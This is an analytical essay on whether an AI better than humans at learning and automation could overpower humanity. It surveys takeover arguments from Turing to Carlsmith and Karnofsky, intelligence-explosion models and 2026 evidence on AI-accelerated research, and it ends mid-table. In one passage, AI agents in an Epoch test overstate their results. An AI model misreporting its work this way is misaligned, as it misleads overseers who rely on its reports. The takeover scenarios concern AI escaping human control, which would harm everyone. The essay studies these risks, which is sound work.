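# Could an AI better than humans at both discovery and automation overpower humanity?

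## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

Since the 1950s, researchers have asked whether thinking machines could take control of the world from humans. One version of the worry concerns an artificial intelligence (AI) that is better than humans at both discovery and automation. It might learn faster than humans, and so discover things that no human yet knows. It might also use machines to do more work than any human workforce could. An AI with both abilities in fields that confer power, such as weapons research, computer security and industry, could invent better tools than its opponents have, and build and use them in quantity. If its lead kept growing and nobody stopped it early, people would eventually lose the means to resist.

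As numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. An AI can learn new domains faster and better than humans can.
2. It can automate action in those domains at scale.
3. It has both abilities in strategically valuable domains, the fields in which superiority gives power over others.
4. The resulting lead outgrows human resources and defences.
5. Nothing stops the AI in time.

Conclusion: the AI could overpower humanity.

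Premises 1 to 3 describe the AI, and premises 4 and 5 describe the world around it. A reader can accept the first three and still reject the conclusion, because a brilliant newcomer with few resources may lose to a mediocre incumbent that has far more. Much of the serious disagreement is about the step from premise 3 to premise 4.

| Part of the argument | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Premise 1: faster learning | How would faster learning give an AI better technology? |
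| Premise 2: automation at scale | How would automation turn discoveries into action on a large scale? |
| Premises 1 and 2 in combination | Why does the argument need both abilities together? |
| The step from premise 3 to premise 4 | Does beating humans in narrow domains add up to power over them? |
| Premise 4: the growing lead | How far can greater intelligence make up for fewer resources? |
| Premises 4 and 5, while humans still run the machines' supply lines | Could an AI take control while it still depends on people? |
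| Premise 5: nothing stops it | Would rivals, defences and early warnings stop it? |
| Outside the premises: motive | Would an AI that could take control have a reason to? |

The pairing of learning with automation is a reconstruction. The literature contains all the parts, but its best-known authors write about superintelligence or list dangerous abilities one by one. Yampolskiy (2020) comes close in *Human ≠ AGI*, where he wrote that an AI need not be general to be dangerous, because superiority in "a few strategic domains" is enough, and an AI that can learn a domain at all will quickly go from below human level to far above it. This covers premises 1 and 3 but not automation, and it appears with little supporting argument in the conclusion of a paper about something else. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) contains something like the missing part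 about automation, in a remark about "technologically autonomous" AI that expands its scientific activity in the physical world beyond what humans can contend with.

### Learning, competence and automation

Premise 1 is about learning, which here means acquiring new knowledge and skills, including through scientific discovery. Learning is different from competence, which is how well a system already performs a task. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticized the standard definitions of superintelligence for conflating the two. People call a child intelligent for learning well, even though the child can do rather little, but they call an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories would stop learning but could still produce brilliant solutions.

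That is a thought experiment for humans, but Drexler pointed out that it is standard practice for software, since each released version of an AI system can be fixed and work without learning anything further.

A frozen program may therefore beat every human at chess and still not satisfy premise 1, because it will play no better next year. Drexler used the distinction to argue that if competence does not require continual learning, a highly competent system can stay stable and fairly predictable, and people have more ways of controlling it than the usual picture of superintelligence suggests.

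Yet his comparison of humans with machines also offers some support for the other side. People learn from their own experiences one at a time and pass on knowledge through teaching and study. AI developers can pool the experience of many copies working in parallel, improve the software centrally, and send the upgrade to every copy. Training another surgeon takes years, whereas a developer with one competent AI system can run ten thousand copies as soon as it has the hardware.

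Automation means getting work done by machines, with little or no human labour, at a scale that depends on the amount of hardware rather than the number of people. For example, a company that uses machine translation can translate ten times as many pages by adding servers instead of hiring translators. Physical work is harder to scale up because it needs robots and factories as well as computers.

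The usual candidate for an AI that would satisfy premise 1 is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many rival definitions. In simple terms, narrow AI performs well in one or a few fields, as a chess program does, while general AI can learn to perform well in almost any field, such as law one month and chemistry the next. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, warned in a footnote that this contrast makes it too easy to confuse the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them.

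In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) define their goal for AI by the ability to learn and drop the word "general". They sort existing definitions of AGI along two axes. One runs from systems that can learn to do tasks to systems that can do them without further learning. The other is scope, which runs from anything at all to the important things that humans do. They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills.

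They object to human-like generality because humans are a poor yardstick. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess for a human but plays far worse than programs that are not especially difficult to write. In practice, anyone who defines advanced AI by what it can do must also test it on an ever-growing list of tasks, whereas speed of adaptation is a single quantity that researchers can try to measure.

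Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk disputed the premise about humans in replies to an earlier form of the argument. They said the argument confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that under real limits of time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. The takeover argument depends little on who is right, because Premise 1 is about relative speed. A mind that could learn anything in unlimited time still loses to one that learns the relevant thing sooner.

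But this proposal only partly fits the argument. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best systems to be specialists, and doubt that an AI that predicts protein structures should also fold laundry. If they are right, the skills that premise 3 brings together might be spread across many separate systems. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability allows for that, since one "system" can consist of many smaller ones interacting. Drexler accepted that there would be many small systems but denied that they would naturally act as one agent with one purpose. So specialisation does not refute premise 3, but the argument still needs a reason why the specialised systems would work together against people.

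### Which domains, and how much of a lead

Carlsmith's examples of tasks that confer power are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. He conceded that the list is imprecise and changes with technology and society. Computer security, for example, is strategically valuable today but did not exist in 1900.

A forum post, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, proposes a stricter threshold, under which an AI agent must be better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. In current conditions, that includes predicting what people and organisations will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and holding to a plan for years while adjusting it. An agent that couldn't physically solve a Rubik's Cube could still meet this threshold, since it could pay or persuade someone else to solve it. The argument therefore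 does not need an AI that is better at everything. The post also counts resources as part of strategic ability, so a superb planner confined to somebody's laptop does not qualify.

People will have AI tools of their own by the time such an AI exists. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a page from a research group that collects arguments about AI's future, therefore compares the AI with humans who have state-of-the-art technology, including other AI systems. By that standard, it is not clear that the AI's advantage would be large. "Better than humans" needs to be read this way throughout the five premises, which makes all of them harder to satisfy.

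The same page discusses headroom, which is how far performance at a task can exceed the best human performance. Tic-tac-toe has none, because a careful human already plays perfectly. Forks have little, because most of their value comes from having a handle with prongs on the end, and people have had that for a long time. The argument requires a lot of headroom in weapons, strategy and persuasion, and nobody can infer that from the headroom in chess.

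Several other terms recur in the debate.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | An AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest | One system that outdoes the best physicists, generals and negotiators at their own work |
| Takeover | AI systems gaining control that humanity as a whole can neither resist nor reverse | AI systems run the armies and power grids, and no alliance of states can dislodge them |
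| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead in power large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination | One party alone can disarm all its rivals at once |
| Intelligence explosion | Rapid, accelerating AI progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI | Each generation of models designs its successor in half the time |
| Industrial explosion | Rapid, accelerating growth of physical production that results when robots and automated factories build more of themselves | Robots build a robot factory, whose robots build two more |
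| Takeoff | The period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it | Six months on a fast view, twenty years on a slow one |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI systems, with the machines and industry that sustain them, that could keep running and multiplying without any humans | Mines, power stations and chip factories that would carry on if every person vanished |

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* calls an AI "prepotent" if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and humanity could not stop it. This means that no group of humans alive at the time could halt or reverse the change, even if every one of them suddenly agreed that they should. A disaster that people fail to stop only because they are quarrelling would not count. The argument that an AI could overpower humanity is about AI that is unstoppable in this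 strict sense.

### "Could" and "would"

The argument concludes that an AI could overpower humanity, but it doesn't show how likely it is to do so. The nuclear powers, for example, could destroy most of the world's large cities and have not done so.

Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length on the risks of advanced AI, draws the sharpest distinction between whether AI could overpower humanity and whether it would try. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that for "some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks who would win. Karnofsky thinks that if the AI systems could win, that is already grounds for concern, because very few things on Earth could end civilisation if they tried. This is a fair reason for caution, but it is not evidence that AI systems will try.

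Other writers also separate an AI's goals from its ability to take control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the risk of AI takeover as the risk that advanced AI is both misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with humanity's, and able to overpower humanity. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, puts bad goals and the capacity to take control in separate steps of the standard case for extinction risk.

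Carlsmith's account is the most exact about what kind of system is at issue. He set three conditions:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks which, at advanced levels of performance, grant significant power in today's world.
- Agentic planning: it pursues objectives by drawing up plans and carrying them out, and it bases those plans on a model of how the world works.
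- Strategic awareness: the model behind its plans is accurate enough to show what would follow if it gained and kept power over people and over its real-world surroundings.

A thermostat fails the planning condition. So does a text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request, because it does not write the plan to achieve an objective of its own. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, does plan, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it acquired more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

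The two-ability argument mainly elaborates the first condition, but it also requires more. Carlsmith required competence at tasks that confer power, and premise 1 adds the ability to keep getting better at them. Planning and awareness concern who wields the power. Without them, superhuman research and automated factories remain tools that people use, perhaps dangerous ones, but not an opponent. An AI that had both could use its abilities for itself, though whether it would want to depends on its motives.

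Carlsmith also admitted that his capability threshold is closer to a necessary condition than a sufficient one, and that some systems which meet it might threaten nobody. The argument therefore also needs premises 4 and 5. The corresponding claim in his own six-premise argument is the fifth premise, that some of the power-seeking scales up until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. In April 2021 he put the chance that all six premises hold by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Those figures include his doubts about motive, incentives and timing, so they don't give the probability of the capability claim alone.

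### How the argument developed

The conclusion predates any careful defence of it. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Turing added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He said little about how each step would lead to the next.

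Irving John Good (1962), a British mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, imagined educating a machine to the level of "the baby Newton and better", teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow. His 1965 paper gave the idea its lasting form. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good defined his machine by competence, as Drexler later objected, but discovery drives the explosion. Good also saw that the outcome depended on whether the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

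An explosion of intelligence does not by itself bring an explosion of power. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) tried to connect the two in a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He thought that readers underrate intelligence because the word makes them picture an unworldly professor. People who object that intelligence is no match for a gun, he wrote, talk "as if guns had grown on trees". Early humans had no impressive claws or teeth, but they overcame lions and wolves by inventing a different kind of contest. On this view, an AI need not compete on human terms in a fixed list of strategic domains, because a better inventor can add new ones.

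The history gives some support to Yudkowsky's conclusion, but less than he thought. Carlsmith observed that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He added that a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Humans seem to have needed culture and numbers as well as intelligence to become powerful, and comparing them with lions doesn't show how much each contributed.

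Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate much of its vocabulary, including "decisive strategic advantage" and the standard definition of superintelligence. Bostrom named particular "superpowers", such as hacking and weapons research, that an intelligent AI could use to gain control, whereas Yudkowsky had written about intelligence in general. Bostrom typically described a single AI agent that pulled ahead of everyone else.

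Drexler criticized that picture in 2019, though he agreed that AI could automate AI research and bring extremely rapid progress. He argued that research consists of many loosely connected tasks, none of which requires a self-transforming agent with universal competence. Such a research system could produce dangerous agents but would not need to contain them. If he is right, premises 1 and 2 could both be true in a world with no AI opponent, and people would already have very powerful tools when the first opponent appeared.

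Carlsmith and Karnofsky both made the argument depend less on a single superintelligent AI. Carlsmith lowered the bar from superintelligence to outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer power, and he laid out his reasoning so that a critic could assign a probability to each step. He put less weight than earlier authors on very sudden progress or on one actor coming to dominate the world. Karnofsky's Cold Takes lowered the bar further, to AI systems with roughly human skills. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it, and he thought that this many coordinated workers could outnumber humanity and command more resources, even if none were individually brilliant. He is the main source for premise 2. In his version, the threat comes almost entirely from automation, and faster learning mostly helps to multiply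 the copies.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its conclusion. That year their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also published *The Problem*, an introduction written independently of the book. *The Problem* emphasises that AI progress has no ceiling at human level. It argues that once people find a way to automate a computational task, computers generally go on to do it far better, far faster and "at far greater scale". Its main example is AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from knowing nothing about Go to playing far better than any human, without access to human games.

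That sentence about automation nearly combines the two abilities. But the Go example is weaker support than it looks, because Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a board that a computer can simulate perfectly, so the program could practise as fast as its hardware allowed. An AI trying to learn how a new weapon behaves, or how a government will respond to a threat, would often have to wait to see what happened in the real world.

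By this time, the idea of a runaway lead had also entered discussions of rivalry between states and companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the claim that automated AI research can give an insurmountable lead in AI, and the separate claim that superintelligent AI will escape human control. A government or company could hold the lead and still control its AI, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence, as a separate danger. The AI itself could overpower humanity only if it, rather than its owners, held the lead.

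## How would faster learning give an AI better technology?

To hold a lead over humanity, an AI would need abilities that people could not soon copy. Under premise 1, those abilities would come from new knowledge. A general learner would pick the field where new knowledge would be most useful, master what people already know there, and then make its own discoveries. It would apply some of those discoveries to AI research, so that it or its successor could learn faster in the next round.

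Even talented people are slow at the first two steps, partly because learning a new field takes years. A virologist with twenty years of training can't become a cryptographer in a few months, and a government short of cryptographers has to wait for universities to train them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Jones (2025) connects this with the "burden of knowledge": as humanity's total knowledge grows, each person can master a smaller share of it, and researchers become narrower. An AI that could draw on many fields at once might see combinations that no specialist would. Jones gives the example of GNoME, an AI tool that searches for new materials among combinations too numerous for people to examine.

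Turning a discovery into a technology can be slow, even for an AI that thinks very fast, because the technology has to be built and tested. With a new battery chemistry, for example, somebody has to make the cells and charge them a thousand times.

The fourth step distinguishes the argument from an ordinary account of scientific progress. Older technologies also helped to improve themselves, since better computer chips run better chip-design software, but people still did most of the designing. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that AI could take over nearly all of it. Their colleagues on the paper include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They think AI companies may automate AI research before most other work because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success, and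 is the work those companies have the most data on. Improved software can also be used in further research almost immediately, whereas improved chips must first be manufactured.

The potential AI workforce is very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

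That estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's models, but the first such systems could need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

### When does the loop speed up?

Adding millions of researchers would speed up progress once, but an intelligence explosion requires progress to keep getting faster afterwards. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple model of when that would happen, assuming that AI does all the research on AI software and the stock of chips stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

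Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before. Two researchers finish the three papers in a month and a half, and every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

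The general version has one parameter, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software quality means how much useful thinking a fixed set of chips can do. Write A for software quality and R for all the research effort so far. A grows as R^r, and because AI does the research, R grows at a rate proportional to A. The rest follows in four lines:

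1. For A to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it.
3. Meanwhile A has doubled, so the AI workforce does research twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, which is 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doublings get shorter. If r is below 1, they get longer. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

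| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | 35 months |
| 1 | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12.0 | 148 months |

With r at 1.25, any number of doublings would take less than 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, in total. The model can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that software would become infinitely good in under four years. A fixed set of chips can do only so much, so r must fall as software approaches the physical limit, reaching zero there. The model is useful only before software gets close to that limit.

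Nobody knows how far above human level the limit lies. Forethought sees no good reason to expect it to be just above, since humans are merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. This is plausible, but only for the room for improvement left in AI research.

The loop could still be dangerous with a value below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Forethought very roughly compares this with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software, better chips and higher spending combined. By then, the systems would already be able to do all of AI research.

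### What do the estimates of r show?

Researchers can estimate r today, while humans still do much of the work, by comparing the growth of research effort with the improvement in software. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition. It used the number of researchers in the field as a stand-in for effort, and measured how quickly the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard fell. Forethought collected that result and several others:

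| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Computer algorithms in general | About 4 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the one for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, and the one in the last row is very rough. That estimate comes from dividing a 28% yearly improvement in the typical algorithm by 7% yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

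Forethought then adjusts the numbers by judgement. It first raises them to about 1 to 4, because the data leave out entirely new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowers them to a final range of about 0.5 to 2, because the historical improvements happened while computing power was growing rapidly. That range includes both a fizzle and an explosion, so the model alone can't show which would happen. Forethought calls an explosion "at least decently likely" under these assumptions, which seems about as strong a claim as the numbers support.

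Chan and colleagues use later estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values of r for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. In their formula, r is λ divided by β, where λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. If software now doubles in quality every four and a half months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's rate would then take five weeks.

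The λ of 1.40 looks odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the forces that slow research down. If doubling the workforce only doubled its output and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, but the six-month difference comes entirely from a parameter that nobody has measured well.

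The data have deeper problems. The estimates measure how efficiently models are trained, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they run. The estimates also mix gains from better ideas with gains from more computing power. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when computing power is plentiful and fairly small gains when it is scarce, so some apparent research progress may come from buying more chips. If so, r would be lower if the stock of chips were fixed. The number of people publishing papers is a crude measure of research effort, and using it could bias the result either way. Finally, economists have tested such models on fields that improved by a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be much faster.

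The forecasts from this work are less extreme than the formula. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports an estimate by Tom Davidson, an economist of AI progress at Forethought. In March 2025 he thought the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years of progress in one year was possible. If a company began with 10 million digital workers, three years of efficiency gains at recent rates would let it run about 270 million on the same chips, and each would be more capable.

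### What if research has to wait?

In the r model, more thinking always speeds up research. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, time for training runs, and materials and measurements from the physical world, and an AI that thinks a hundred times faster wouldn't get any of these proportionally sooner.

Computing power is the most serious constraint on AI research itself. Forethought replies that better software lets researchers run experiments with less of it. If researchers learned to train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, on a laptop, then everyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large workforce of careful AI researchers could also catch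 bugs before an experiment starts, choose the most informative experiments, and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.

The first reply is weaker than it looks, because the discovery that lets a researcher train an old model on a laptop also lets a company train a much larger model in its data centre, and the company may need to test its next idea at that larger scale. Chan and colleagues report that if the compute needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data imply that software alone cannot produce an explosion, and greater efficiency does not by itself solve the problem. The loop can continue if small experiments remain informative. They call the evidence mixed, and the companies that run the experiments hold most of the data that could settle the question.

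The largest training runs can take three months or more, which would also slow the loop if each generation of AI had to wait that long for the next. But a company can shorten them. If better methods made training 30 times more efficient, for example, the company could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. It can also improve an existing model with shorter additional training. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because nobody knows how far a company can shorten the runs without losing the improvement.

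Data is a different kind of limit, and it affects some fields much more than others. AI companies have relied on text from the internet, which Chan and colleagues expect to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having a model attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that a program confirms are correct. This partly works for AI research too, because an AI can change a training method, run it and measure the result. But progress in biology may depend on experiments that are slow, expensive and noisy.

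### How much is extra intelligence worth?

Jones's model quantifies the bottleneck objection. It divides a research project into many tasks, some for people and some for machines, and calculates how much faster the project would advance if AI became much better at some of them. The result depends on how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest. In the central case, overall progress is a harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, a kind of average dominated by the lowest values. If two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1 and one output becomes infinite, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

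Jones begins with a project that spends two-thirds of its budget on people and one-third on machines, materials and buildings. Even infinite intelligence then has a limited effect unless it covers enough of the work:

| What AI can do infinitely well | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of the non-human tasks | 1.44 times as fast |
| All of the non-human tasks | 2.25 times as fast |
| All of the non-human tasks and a quarter of the human tasks | 4 times as fast |
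| All of the non-human tasks and 90% of the human tasks | 225 times as fast |

In the second row, the machine tasks cost nothing and take no time. Removing their delay makes the project 1.5 times as fast, and spending the money saved on the remaining tasks speeds it up by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. By the same arithmetic, the project can't become ten times as fast until AI takes over roughly half of the human tasks, however good it is at the others.

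Jones has some evidence that bottlenecks are this strong. An earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields, found a value close to the harmonic mean for the typical field. But it measured the effect of changing the people in a team, and machines might combine differently. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly as much. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, transformed one step in drug design, but a drug still has to be tested in cells, animals and humans.

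This is a strong reply to anyone who infers fast technological progress from intelligence alone. It is weaker against premise 1 in its full form, because Jones's low ceilings apply to an AI that is extraordinarily good at a fixed set of tasks, and a general learner would keep adding tasks. Jones accepts that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. He expects a modest acceleration in drug development and particle physics, because experiments make up so much of the work. Robots might take over some of those experiments, but that depends on automation.

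Jones adds that bottlenecks would apply again in the economy as a whole, since slow industries hold back average growth. That matters much less for whether an AI could overpower humanity, because it could gain a dangerous advantage in computer security even if house-building stayed slow.

Together, the two models suggest that an explosion would come first in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can run the whole experiment. New weapons and materials would come later, at a pace set largely by laboratories and test sites.

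### What happened in 2026?

Chan and colleagues note that AI's recent progress in mathematics has relied on fast, verifiable feedback. For example, a computer checks every step of a proof written in the language Lean. They think AI could become superhuman in mathematics and computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general.

Mathematics is also the field where Jones's bottlenecks are weakest. An AI can try an argument, learn within minutes whether it is valid, and try again, without buying equipment or waiting for anything to grow. So success in mathematics is poor evidence of how fast an AI could learn to build a new engine.

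Work on software shows a similar pattern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the independent evaluator METR, finds that the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but those measurements are less certain.

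The most direct evidence about the feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a news report on the assessment, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said they would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

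The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less finely tuned to such tests than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

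It is unclear how much of the acceleration in AI capabilities comes from AI improving AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may be part of the explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to these models. A new kind of model can raise scores quickly without AI doing any of the research, and METR itself thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

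Outsiders cannot check the most important part of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also points out that the public models alone could fit one sudden jump in otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models make continuing acceleration the better reading.

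There was also disagreement about whether Anthropic had already crossed its own warning thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had also passed its separate threshold for dramatic acceleration. She calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

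That conclusion depends mostly on whether its condition holds. The r model predicts a doubled pace when a large AI workforce first arrives, whether r is 1.25 or 0.8, and only the later doublings distinguish the two cases. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He rejects the most severe bottleneck theories because Anthropic had already doubled its pace without running out of computing power for experiments. He still finds milder theories plausible, in which the shortage begins to slow progress somewhat later.

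In October 2026, Epoch AI tested the kind of discovery that the loop would need (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The AI agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

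This result covers only one method and a handful of models, and AI systems that fail at this today may manage it in a few months. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that AI research is just another field with checkable answers. The agents could measure whether a training method worked, but they were worse than the human inventors at turning those measurements into good new ideas, and they misjudged what they had achieved. Anthropic's faster progress may therefore come mostly from AI that carries out human researchers' ideas quickly. A company can double its pace that way without having an AI that could run the loop alone.

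Where answers are harder to check, the evidence is thinner and less favourable to premise 1. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities. Most strategically valuable domains are more like this office work than like formal proofs or Go.

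## How would automation turn discoveries into action on a large scale?

A discovery gives nobody power until somebody acts on it. A government with a better drone design still needs people to write the software, order the parts and assemble ten thousand drones. Under premise 2, machines would do that work. Part of it is digital labour, which a person could do remotely from a computer, and the rest is physical.

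### How many digital workers could run at once?

Training an AI system takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the developer can run many copies on the same computers. In an estimate on Cold Takes, Karnofsky applies this reasoning to the first AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person could do remotely. His inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing such an AI might need, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations.

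1. Training the system takes 10^30 FLOP.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years.

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts this AI workforce at 5–10% of the world's roughly 5 billion working-age people, or more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. He counts each copy as one worker, which is cautious in one respect, since a copy running day and night would work more than four times the hours of a full-time employee.

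The result moves in direct proportion to both inputs, and nobody knows either of them well:

| Training (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 (Karnofsky) | 10^14 (Karnofsky) | 300 million |
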